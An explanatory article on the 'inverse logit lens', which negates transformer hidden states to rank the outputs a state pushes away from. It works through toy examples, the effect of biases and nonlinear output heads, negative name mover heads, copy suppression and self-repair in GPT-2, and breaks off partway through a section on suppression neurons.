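# The inverse logit lens: negating hidden states to find suppressed outputs in transformers

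## How a hidden state is turned into scores for possible outputs

The logit lens is a technique for examining transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models and many models of genes, proteins and DNA. It converts a transformer's intermediate hidden state into a score for each possible output. The inverse logit lens multiplies the hidden state by minus one first, so the outputs that the original state points away from get the highest scores. People who use it often call these outputs "suppressed". Whether that word is accurate depends on how a transformer computes its scores and what a low score means.

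### Tokens, updates and the hidden state

A transformer works on tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and usually an amino acid in a protein model. The logit lens was first used on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Many newer models have larger vocabularies.

The model first looks up a vector for each input token, its embedding. In the largest GPT-2 this vector has 1,600 entries. From then on every position in the text carries one vector of that width, the hidden state, and 48 layers modify it in turn. A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward layer, made up of many neurons, transforms what is already at the position. Neither kind overwrites the hidden state. Each computes a vector of its own, an update,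 and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll this rule into a single sum. With h_0 for the embedding, and a_k and m_k for the attention and feed-forward updates of layer k, the hidden state after layer l is

h_l = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_l + m_l)

Many papers call this running total the residual stream.

In a toy model whose hidden states have four entries, the embedding is (1, 1, 0, 0) and only two components act on it. The first adds (3, 0, −1, 0) and the second adds (−1, 0, 0, 1). The last hidden state is the sum of these three vectors, (3, 1, −1, 1).

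### The output head

The output head is everything between the last hidden state and the scores. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, note that virtually all widely used language models have a final normalisation step, which a linear layer follows. Two versions of the normalisation are common:

RMSNorm(h) = h / √(ε + mean of h²)

LayerNorm(h) = (h − mean of h) / √(ε + variance of h)

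The mean and variance are computed over the entries of that one vector, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Models commonly then multiply each entry by a learned scale, γ, and some also add a learned bias, β.

RMSNorm keeps the direction of the hidden state and discards its length, so doubling every entry has practically no effect on the result. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the average entry. On the toy state (3, 1, −1, 1), RMSNorm gives about (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58) and LayerNorm gives about (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). The second and fourth entries become zero under LayerNorm because they equal the average, 1.

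The model then applies the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. It multiplies each row by the normalised state, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get that token's raw score, or logit. A logit is large and positive when the row and the state point in similar directions, and negative when they point in opposing directions. Some models also add a fixed bias for each token. GPT-2 reuses its input embedding matrix as the unembedding matrix.

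Suppose the toy vocabulary has three tokens, with rows (1, 0, −1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1, 0, 0) for "dog" and (−1, 0, 0, 0) for "tin". With LayerNorm and no learned scale or bias, the logits are 2.83 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and −1.41 for "tin".

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For token i with logit z_i,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The toy model gives "cat" 93.2%, "dog" 5.5% and "tin" 1.3%.

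### Why the sign of one logit means nothing

Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because each exp(z_i) becomes exp(c) · exp(z_i) and the factor exp(c) cancels from the numerator and denominator. For example, subtracting 3 from the toy logits gives −0.17, −3 and −4.41, which are all negative, but "cat" still has a probability of 93.2%. A footnote in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) states that logits have no absolute scale.

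In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) subtracted one shared vector from every row of the unembedding matrix. For any given hidden state, this shifts all logits by the same amount, so the predictions don't change. They did this for compression, because some of these equivalent matrices can be rounded to low precision with much less damage than others. Before any rounding, they checked that the shifted matrices reproduced the original predictions. For ordinary output heads, the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, was around one billionth or less. Two copies of a model can therefore make the same predictions while giving negative logits to different tokens.

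Gemma 4, a Google model, is an exception because it passes its logits through a soft-cap, a curve that squashes large values, before the softmax. Adding a constant to every logit before the cap changes the gaps between tokens, so Kadav and colleagues had to restore the offset there to keep the predictions intact. A constant added after the cap still cancels in the softmax.

A token's logit is therefore meaningful only relative to another token's logit or to the average over the vocabulary. Finlayson and colleagues use the average, since subtracting it from every logit doesn't change the probabilities. In the toy model, this gives scores of 2.36, −0.47 and −1.89, and the score for "dog" falls from exactly zero to below zero.

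### The logit lens

The output head normally runs once, on the last hidden state. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* what happens when one runs it on the earlier ones as well. All the hidden states have the same width, so nothing in the mathematics prevents it. In its usual form the reading after layer l is

logits_l = W_U · norm(h_l)

where norm is the model's own final normalisation. The surprise was that the results made sense. On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the earliest layers of GPT-2 gave either nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. Later layers gave better ones, and the scores converged gradually on the final prediction. In most cases the model's eventual first choice already ranked high by the middle layers.

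In single predictions, the lens shows how the model's guess changes across layers. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess was "million" before it settled on a comma, although the text continued with "billion". The later guesses therefore approach the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is right. This convergence can also happen late. In a passage that repeated a sentence opening about the word "plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top guess only in the last layers.

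Nostalgebraist offered two reasons why the logit lens works. Components add to the hidden state without replacing it, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use from layer to layer. The usual penalty on large weights during training also favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work, because a network could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, but the lens would produce gibberish.

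Published versions of the formula differ in whether and how they normalise the hidden state, which can affect the rankings. *VISIT* (2023) applies the final layer norm, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) also normalises the state first. Barez and colleagues write the product W_U · h_l without normalisation, as do Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. The original post applied the normalisation without its learned scale. Omitting an RMSNorm that has no learned scale changes the size of the scores but not their order. Omitting LayerNorm's centring, or the learned scale or bias, can change the order, so the resulting ranking may differ from the one the model's output head would give.

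*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a reading at layer 10 as exactly the output the model would produce if every later layer added nothing. Later layers do add something, however, and *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that they may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. Information that the model relies on later may also never appear as a high-ranking token. Zhang and colleagues class the method as correlational, meaning that it shows what can be decoded from a state but not whether the model uses it. Later lenses, such as the tuned lens, learn a correction for each layer to reduce the mismatch with the model's final output.

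### Reading, removing and replacing a single update

The hidden state is a sum, so the same projection works on its parts. Direct logit attribution multiplies one component's update, instead of the whole state, with the unembedding matrix. The result is that component's direct contribution to each logit. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) credits the method to Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Wang and colleagues (2022), and writes the decomposition without normalisation. To include it, one treats the divisor, which depends on the whole state, as a fixed number. In the toy model the contributions then add up exactly:

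| | cat | dog | tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.71 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| First update | 2.83 | −0.35 | −1.77 |
| Second update | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Logit | 2.83 | 0 | −1.41 |

The second update lowers the score for "cat" and raises the score for "tin", although "cat" still has the highest total score by a wide margin. The logit lens would not reveal this change at the last layer because it shows only the total.

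Real networks contain components of this kind. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes attention heads in a model that places digits in a grid. When a digit is already in a column, one such head lowers that digit's logit for every cell of the column and slightly raises it in neighbouring columns. When the digit is absent, the head raises its logit throughout the column. This is a very clear example because the rules of the puzzle determine in advance which digits' logits should go down.

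The method measures only a component's direct effect on the scores, hence the word "direct" in its name. A component may matter mainly because later components use its update. In that case, according to *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), projecting the update straight onto the vocabulary picks up a side effect and gives an illusory interpretation.

Ablation tests a component by removing its contribution. The researcher sets the component's update to zero, or to its average over many inputs, then runs the rest of the network and measures how the output changes. The average is often safer, since a zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

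Even the toy model shows that ablation and attribution can disagree. Without the second update, the hidden state is (4, 1, −1, 0) and the logits are 2.67, 0 and −1.60, the same as the logit lens shows after the first update. The probability of "cat" falls from 93.2% to 92.3%, even though the second update's direct contribution to "cat" was negative. This happens because the update had also reduced the spread of the hidden state, and hence the number that LayerNorm divides by. With only two components, the effect is small. In a network with dozens of layers, later components also change their outputs when an update is removed.

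Activation patching replaces a component's update with the update it computed on a different input. If the output moves towards the answer for that other input, the substituted update carried information that the model uses. *A Primer* illustrates this with a single patched feed-forward update that flips a prediction from "Italy" to "France". Some authors treat ablation as a special case of patching in which the replacement is zero or an average, but Zhang and colleagues keep the two terms separate.

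### Next-token and masked models

GPT-2 is a next-token model. At each position it can use only that position and earlier ones, and it uses the last hidden state there to score candidates for the next token. A masked model, such as Google's BERT, receives input in which a special marker replaces some of the tokens. It reads the context on both sides and uses the hidden state at a marked position to score candidates for the original token. *A Primer* covers next-token models but notes that most of its account also holds for encoder-only models, which include BERT.

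Next-token models and masked models both use a sum of updates, an unembedding matrix and a softmax, but a low score means something different in each. In a next-token model it means the token is unlikely to come next, while at a masked position it means the token fits poorly with the surrounding tokens. The output head can also differ. BERT's has an extra learned layer between the last hidden state and the unembedding matrix, so a logit lens that skips this layer does not apply the model's own output head.

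Researchers normally read the top of a logit lens ranking to find out which outputs a hidden state favours. In a language model, the bottom of the ranking is tens of thousands of tokens long, and most of those tokens may be there simply because nothing in the context makes them relevant. Flipping the sign of the hidden state is an attempt to find the tokens at that end that the model is suppressing.

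## What negating the hidden state computes

The inverse logit lens adds one step to the logit lens. It starts from the hidden state h_l that the model holds at one position after layer l, and the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the input and copy h_l.
2. Multiply every entry of the copy by −1.
3. Apply the model's output head to the result.
4. Rank all outputs by score, highest first.

The ranked list is the negated reading. If the output head consists only of a normalisation and an unembedding matrix, the scores are

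negated logits_l = W_U · norm(−h_l)

The model's own prediction doesn't change, because the later layers still receive the original h_l.

In the toy model, negating the last hidden state (3, 1, −1, 1) gives (−3, −1, 1, −1). LayerNorm turns this into (−1.41, 0, 1.41, 0), and the logits are −2.83 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 1.41 for "tin". "Tin", which ranked last in the ordinary reading, now ranks first.

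The output head is worth testing before the hidden state is negated. A mistake such as normalising twice is harder to notice in a negated reading, since nobody knows in advance what a list of very unlikely tokens should look like. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, describes a suitable check for the ordinary lens. The researchers applied the final normalisation exactly once and confirmed, for every prompt, that the reading at the last layer matched the model's output.

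### The name

"Inverse logit lens" is not a standard term, and no paper is generally credited with introducing it. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia et al., 2026) lists nine published lenses that use a linear map to turn a model's internal vectors into scores over the vocabulary. They include the original logit lens and the paper's own OmniLens, and none of them flips the sign. Since at least 2022, researchers have flipped the sign of individual attention heads' contributions, but under other names.

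The word "inverse" is also ambiguous. In mathematics it usually means undoing an operation, but the inverse logit lens only flips a sign. Undoing the output head is a different procedure. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows how to recover the final hidden state from a model's output probabilities, up to a linear transformation. The inverse logit lens is also unrelated to the inverse-logit function, or sigmoid, which Gelman and Pittau define as e^x / (1 + e^x) in *Logistic and Inverse logistic functions*, and to the method in *Backward Lens* (2024), which projects gradients rather than hidden states into the vocabulary. Giving the formula and showing where the minus sign goes avoids this ambiguity.

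### Why the list is the ordinary one upside down

A function f is odd if f(−x) = −f(x) for every x. Both common normalisations are odd as long as they have no learned bias.

RMSNorm divides the hidden state by a number that depends only on the squares of its entries. Squaring removes the signs, so h and −h have the same divisor, and only the entries on top of the fraction change sign. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean. The mean of −h is minus the mean of h, so each centred entry also changes sign, while the variance, an average of squares, stays the same. Multiplying by the learned scale γ afterwards doesn't affect the argument. In both cases

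norm(−h) = −norm(h)

Multiplication by the unembedding matrix is linear, so the minus sign passes straight through it:

W_U · norm(−h) = −W_U · norm(h)

Negating the hidden state flips the sign of every logit without changing its size, which reverses the ranking of the tokens. A soft-cap like Gemma 4's does not affect this reversal, because it is an increasing function, which preserves the order of the logits.

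Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, writes a token's logit as the length of the hidden state times the length of the token's row in the unembedding matrix times the cosine of the angle between them. Negation reverses the state's direction, which flips the sign of every cosine. The state's length is the same for all tokens and can't affect their order, but the row's length differs from token to token and can. For example, if the state has length 1, a token with a row of length 2 and a cosine of −0.4 has a logit of −0.8, and a token with a row of length 0.7 and a cosine of −1 has a logit of −0.7. Negation changes these to 0.8 and 0.7, so the first token ranks higher, although the state points more directly away from the second.

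Since the order is simply reversed, the negated reading holds no new information. Sorting the ordinary scores from lowest to highest gives the same list without a second pass through the output head. Someone who can see only the model's probabilities can even calculate the negated ones. Because exp(−z_i) equals 1/exp(z_i), the weight of output i after negation is

q_i = (1/p_i) / Σ_j (1/p_j)

where p_i is its ordinary probability. The result in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* leads to the same conclusion by another route. The logarithms of ratios between output probabilities are a linear transformation of the state that the unembedding matrix receives. With enough suitably chosen tokens, those ratios contain all the information in that state, so changing its sign cannot reveal anything that the ordinary probabilities lack.

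### What the softmax weights mean

Negation changes the softmax values. Suppose three outputs have raw scores of 2, 1 and −1. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Negation changes the scores to −2, −1 and 1, and the softmax values become about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84.

The softmax shares always sum to 1, so unless all the scores are equal, some output must receive the largest share, even in a network where no component lowers any score. The last figure, 84%, is therefore not the probability that the model is suppressing output 3.

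An output's weight also depends on which other outputs are in the list. If a fourth output also has a score of −1, the weight of output 3 drops from 0.84 to 0.46, even though its own score is unchanged and its ordinary probability only falls from 3.5% to 3.4%. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the total may be split among thousands of low-scoring tokens, so even the token with the largest weight can have a tiny one, however low its ordinary score was.

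Ordinary probabilities have a meaning because training adjusts them to match how often each token occurs in a given context. Training never uses the negated weights, and the model never picks a token from them. The 1/p_i formula also magnifies differences among extremely unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of one in ten billion gets ten times the weight of a token with a probability of one in a billion, although this difference hardly matters for prediction.

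Negating the hidden state reverses the gaps between raw scores but doesn't change their size. For example, output 2 was 2 points above output 3 and is now 2 points below it. Ranks and score gaps are therefore safer to report than softmax weights.

### Biases do not change sign

The proof fails if the output head adds a fixed bias b_i to each output i's score, because negating the hidden state doesn't change the bias. If s_i is the part of the score that depends on the hidden state, the ordinary score is z_i = s_i + b_i. After negation, the score is −s_i + b_i = 2b_i − z_i. The 2b_i term can differ between outputs, so the new ranking may not be the exact reverse of the ordinary one.

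Suppose the three outputs from the last example have biases of 0, 0 and −3:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part that depends on the state | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Ordinary score | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Negated state, bias kept | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Negated state, bias left out | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Output 3 ranks last in the ordinary reading, with a probability of about 0.2%. Negating the hidden state but keeping the bias puts output 2 first. Output 3 is still last, now tied with output 1, which ranks first in the ordinary reading at 73%. Both the hidden state and the bias lower output 3's score, but negation reverses only the hidden state's effect, and the large negative bias outweighs that reversed effect.

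A model's logits can include a bias even if the model has no explicit output biases. GPT-2 has none, but its final LayerNorm adds a learned vector β to the normalised state. Multiplying β by the unembedding matrix gives each token a score that is the same for every input. Passing a vector of zeros through the head, including the final LayerNorm, gives the total fixed score for each token, because normalising zeros gives zeros and leaves only the contributions of β and any output biases.

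Whether to include the bias depends on the question. To find the outputs to which the model assigns the lowest probability, one should include it, because it is part of the model's real prediction. But the bias is the same for every input, so an output that is rare in the training data may have a strongly negative bias and rank near the bottom almost everywhere. To find the outputs whose scores this hidden state lowers most, one should leave the bias out, as in the last row of the table. Feeding −h into the model's existing output head negates the state but keeps the bias, which gives neither ranking.

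The tuned lens has the same problem at an earlier step. In the notation of Pettyjohn and colleagues, it multiplies the hidden state h by a learned matrix L and adds a learned bias b before the usual normalisation and unembedding. Negating h before this correction gives −Lh + b, while negating the result gives −(Lh + b). Only the second version reverses the tuned lens's token ranking, assuming the output head adds no bias. In the first version, the bias is added before normalisation, so one cannot simply subtract it from the scores afterwards.

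Another reason to negate the hidden state after the correction is that the learned map was not trained on negated states, so it may not work on them. Pettyjohn and colleagues note that the map has to be accurate only on the states a model actually produces.

### Output heads with a nonlinear layer

The extra layer in BERT's output head, also used in many later masked models, multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix and then applies GELU. This function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero, so it turns 2 into 1.95 but −2 into −0.05. ReLU, a simpler function, replaces every negative number with zero. Neither function is odd, so negating its input does not negate its output.

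Negating a hidden state before ReLU can give a different result from negating it afterwards, as a small head with no biases or normalisation shows. The head applies ReLU to a state with two entries, then multiplies the result by the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) to produce three outputs. The state (2, −1) becomes (2, 0) after ReLU, which makes the first output the highest. Negating the state before ReLU gives (−2, 1), which becomes (0, 1) and makes the second output the highest. Negating after ReLU gives (−2, 0), which makes the third output the highest.

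| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Flip before ReLU | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip after ReLU | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Negating the hidden state after ReLU moves output 3 from last place to first, while negating it before ReLU puts output 2 first. In the ordinary reading, only the first entry passes through ReLU, so it alone determines the scores. Negating before ReLU zeroes that entry and lets the second one through, even though the second had no influence on the original prediction. With GELU instead of ReLU, the scores shift slightly, but output 2 still ranks first when the negation comes before the activation.

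This kind of negated reading adds information that the ordinary list lacks, but the information is about how the output head responds to an artificial state. An output can top the negated list even if it wasn't unlikely to begin with. In the example, output 2 did so after being the second choice out of three.

One can test what kind of head a model has by scoring a state and its negative, then averaging the two scores for each output. If the head is odd, every average is zero. If it has biases but no nonlinear layer, the averages equal the fixed scores from the biases and are the same for every state. In the ReLU example the averages are 1, 0.5 and −1, and doubling the state doubles them, so a bias cannot explain them. The test also matters for biological models such as Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells, which the survey *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing* describes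 as a stack of six BERT layers with a masked-model output layer on top.

Some models have even more computation between the state of interest and the scores. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examines Huginn, a language model that passes its hidden state through the same block of layers repeatedly. Two further transformer blocks, called the coda, then prepare the result for the output. The researchers read the hidden states with both the ordinary logit lens, which skips the coda, and a "coda lens", which includes it. The logit lens applies only RMSNorm and the unembedding matrix here, so negating the state just reverses the token ranking. Negating the state before the coda gives its two blocks an input they would not normally receive. Their attention heads also draw on other positions, so the result may depend on whether one negates the state at a single position or at all of them. Negating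 after the coda avoids both problems.

The same distinction applies to any transformer, since the layers after layer 10 together act like one large nonlinear head for the state at layer 10. Replacing that state with its negative and running the remaining layers is an intervention on the model, and its result can differ completely from a negated reading at layer 10.

### The bottom of the list, the negated state and the negated update

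The simplest way to find low-scoring outputs is to read the bottom of the ordinary list. This requires no negation, handles biases and nonlinear layers exactly as the model does, and preserves the usual meaning of the probabilities. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, does this for features, which are directions in the space of hidden states that often correspond to a recognisable concept. *SCOPE* (2025) explains that the site multiplies a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and shows both ends of the resulting list. The tokens at the lower end are labelled "top negative logits", and *SCOPE* describes them as the ones most suppressed when the feature is active. Negating the direction would put the same tokens first, because the calculation is linear.

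A researcher who already has a particular output in mind can track its score directly, without looking at the bottom of the list. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tracks the scores of chosen answers from layer to layer, measuring them before the attention heads and again before the feed-forward layer. This can show where in the network an answer's score falls, which a single list cannot show.

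Negating the whole state is mainly a convenience. Many tools print only the ten or twenty highest-scoring tokens, and feeding them −h makes them print the lowest-scoring ones instead. If the head has no biases and no nonlinear layer, this reverses the ranking exactly. For any other head, sorting the ordinary scores in ascending order is easier and safer.

Negating a single update, rather than the whole hidden state, shows which outputs one component directly pushes down. The results can be very different. In the toy model, negating the last hidden state puts "tin" on top and "cat" last, whereas negating only the second update puts "cat" on top, because that update lowered its score.

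Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a flip of this kind to study attention heads in the 12-layer GPT-2 small. They gave the model sentences that name two people and break off just before one of them receives something. If Mary and John are at a store and John hands someone a drink, the next word should be "Mary". A few heads, which the researchers called name mover heads, copy the name they attend to into the prediction. Two others, the negative name mover heads, also attend to names but lower the score of the name they attend to.

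To test whether the heads do this for names in general, the researchers took the hidden state at a name after the first feed-forward layer and multiplied it by the matrix that determines what a head adds when it attends to that position. They converted the result into token scores and checked whether the name was among the top five. A head's copy score was the share of 1,000 samples that passed this test. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, the researchers flipped the sign of the matrix and repeated the test. The name reached the top five in 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head.

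This use of the flip is much stronger than reading a negated list without a prediction. The researchers specified in advance which token should appear at the top, measured how often it did, and compared the result with the average head. The sign flip was still optional. *VISIT* examined the same kind of prompt in the same model and recognised the negative name movers from the low probability of "Mary" in an unflipped projection of each head's output.

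Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the idea to whole models without running any text through them. For each attention head, they calculated a table with one row per input token and one column per output token. Each entry estimates how strongly the head promotes the output token when it attends to the input token. They then compared the table with lists of related words, such as countries and their capitals. If a head promotes capitals, "Paris" should have one of the highest scores in the row for "France". To find heads that suppress capitals, they negated each row and checked its highest scores again. In GPT-2 and most other models, they generally counted a pair as a match if the second word was in the top 10, and they credited a head with the relation if at least 15% of pairs matched. The table comes from matrix multiplication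 alone, with the head's biases left out, so the top of a negated row is exactly the bottom of the original.

For an update, unlike a whole hidden state, one should leave out the output head's fixed biases, because they don't come from the component and could easily outweigh a small update. The divisor in the normalisation doesn't affect how outputs rank within one update, but it does matter when comparing the size of effects. Wang and colleagues noted that their measurements of what heads contribute to each name lacked this scaling. The correlations were similar when they tried to approximate it.

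A correctly calculated negated update can still be misleading. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studied a four-layer transformer in which some heads consistently erase what earlier heads have added to the hidden state. An erasing head's update largely cancels the earlier one, and may only clear out information that the model no longer needs. Negating that update would still bring up the tokens that the earlier heads had favoured, making it look as if the erasing head were suppressing them.

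## What suppression means inside a network

Researchers use the word "suppressed" for at least four different things:

- Low score: an output's logit is low compared with other outputs, whatever the reason.
- Decline across layers: an output's score rises in earlier layers and falls in later ones.
- Negative write: a component's update lowers an output's logit directly.
- Causal suppression: removing or replacing a component makes an output more likely.

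Hidden states are enough to show whether an output has a low score or whether its score declines across layers. Finding a negative write requires examining a component's own update, and establishing causal suppression requires an experiment on the running model. Negating a hidden state only ranks outputs from lowest score to highest.

### The four senses in one example

Suppose a model has hidden states with two entries and no normalisation or biases, so each output's logit is the dot product of its row and the state. The four outputs have rows A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −0.2). The embedding is (2, 0). One component adds (0, 3), which makes the state (2, 3). A later component adds (0, −2), which leaves (2, 1).

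| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the later update | 2 | 3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| Later update's contribution | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Final score | 2 | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Score from the negated final state | −2 | −1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Score from the negated update | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Probability with the later update | 66.8% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| Probability without it | 26.2% | 71.3% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

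B's score rises from 0 to 3 and then falls to 1, which is a decline across layers. The later component contributes −2 to the score, which is a negative write. Removing that component would raise B's probability from 24.6% to 71.3%, so this is also causal suppression. But B still ranks second of four, so its score isn't low. Negating the state reverses the ranking, which puts C first and B third.

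C's score is −2 at the embedding, and neither component changes it. C ranks first in the negated reading only because its row points away from the state. The later update raised D's score, yet D still ranks above B in the negated reading.

Negating the later update instead of the hidden state ranks B first. With only the hidden states, one can get the same result by subtracting the scores before the update from the scores after it and finding the largest drop. The subtraction is exact here because the model has no normalisation.

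The mismatch between the two readings extends beyond this example. Lowering an output that is already unlikely hardly changes the model's prediction. If another component pushed C from −2 down to −4, A's probability would rise only from 66.8% to 67.5%, whereas lowering B by the same amount raised it from 26.2% to 66.8%. Training favors components that change the prediction, so suppressing components should act mostly on outputs that other components have made likely. Those outputs often stay near the top of the ranking after suppression, where a negated reading of the state won't show them.

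### Attention heads that lower the right answer

The best-known suppressing components are the two negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which lower the score of a name they attend to. Even with these heads active, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples of a task where it had to continue a sentence with, for example, "Mary" rather than "John". The correct name had an average probability of 49%, and its logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's.

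To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only selected routes through the network. They ran the model on each sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then inserted one head's output from the copy into the original run, but only along routes to the final scores that bypass all other attention heads. If the gap between the two names' scores shrinks, the head was contributing to the correct answer. The gap shrank sharply for the three name movers. It grew for heads 10.7 and 11.10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero), so these two heads had been reducing the correct name's lead.

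The heads therefore meet the definitions of both negative write and causal suppression. But "Mary" usually remains the model's top prediction, so negating the last hidden state would rank it at or near the bottom.

Wang and colleagues speculated that training produces heads that lower the right answer's probability because these heads help the model hedge. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. If the model is choosing between two names, lowering its confidence in one from 99% to 90% raises the loss by about 0.10 when that name is right and reduces it by about 2.30 when it is wrong. The hedge therefore reduces the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

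### Copy suppression

The names task is narrow, and a head may do something quite different on other text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what head 10.7 does across OpenWebText, an open reproduction of the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They found that its main job is to stop the model from repeating words too readily. The mechanism has three steps:

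1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head's update lowers the token's logit, which leaves more probability for other continuations, such as "war".

The researchers first looked at the 5% of completions on which the head had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its contribution to reducing the model's loss. In a sample of these, 80% met three conditions, one for each step. The suppressed token was among the top ten in a logit lens reading of the state the head receives, it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most, which are at the bottom of the list for the head's update.

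Next they examined the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary of about 50,000, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. In 84.70% of cases, the token itself was among the ten that the head would lower most. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, the figure was 78.24%. They also checked which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the strongest match was an earlier copy of the same token. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the head might have been matching similar vectors. The match was much weaker when the researchers used input vectors on both sides, which counts against that explanation.

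Their most demanding test was an ablation that removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's output only for the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly there, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lay along the source token's own row of the unembedding matrix, and only if it lowered that token's score. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after this ablation, D_kept, and compared it with the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average, D_removed:

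share of effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

The full ablation preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the predictions. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1%, and restricting only where it attends preserved 95.2%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most, the full ablation preserved 88.1%. About a quarter of the head's overall effect remains unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues did not work out exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

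The reason such heads form is also uncertain. Head 10.7 reduces a measure of the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. This fits the hedging idea, but the reduction could be a side effect if the head developed to prevent naive copying. The head may also correct a tendency to repeat the current token, which GPT-2 may have because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. That can't fully explain copy suppression, because McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of it in Pythia, a family of open language models whose two matrices are separate.

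These results come from GPT-2, a 2019 model. They show that a trained transformer can contain a dedicated suppressing head, but not how much current models rely on such heads. Even in GPT-2 medium, where the attention test picked out two of the three heads that most strongly opposed the correct name, the researchers had no detailed account of the mechanism.

### Self-repair

Causal suppression is harder to measure than the toy example suggests, because other components may change their output when a researcher removes one. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the gap between the correct and incorrect names fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

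McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the gap before and after removing the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation. They suppressed "Mary" less because the prediction for her name was already weaker, rather than taking over the name movers' function.

Suppose the name movers add 5 to the score for "Mary" and the negative heads respond by subtracting 2, for a net gain of 3. Removing the name movers also removes the negative heads' subtraction, so the score falls by only 3 and the ablation makes the name movers look less important than they are.

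Backup heads account for much of the remaining compensation. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and they raise its score when they do attend to it. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads more active, whereas it makes negative heads less active.

Self-repair can also hide suppression. Head 11.10 suppresses a token less when head 10.7 has already lowered the token's score, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress the token more. Ablating 10.7 alone may therefore raise the token's probability only slightly, even if 10.7's negative write was large. It is therefore worth reporting a component's direct contribution as well as the effect of removing it, and testing components with similar functions together.

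### Prediction and suppression neurons

Feed-forward layers also contain suppressing components. Each neuron multiplies its fixed output vector, w_out, by a number called its activation and adds the result to the hidden state. Ignoring normalisation, the product W_U · w_out gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's logit when its activation is 1. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) classified neurons by how these effects are distributed across tokens.

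They relied on two statistics. If e_i is the effect on token i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the effects, then

skew = mean of ((e_i − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = mean of ((e_i − μ) / σ)⁴

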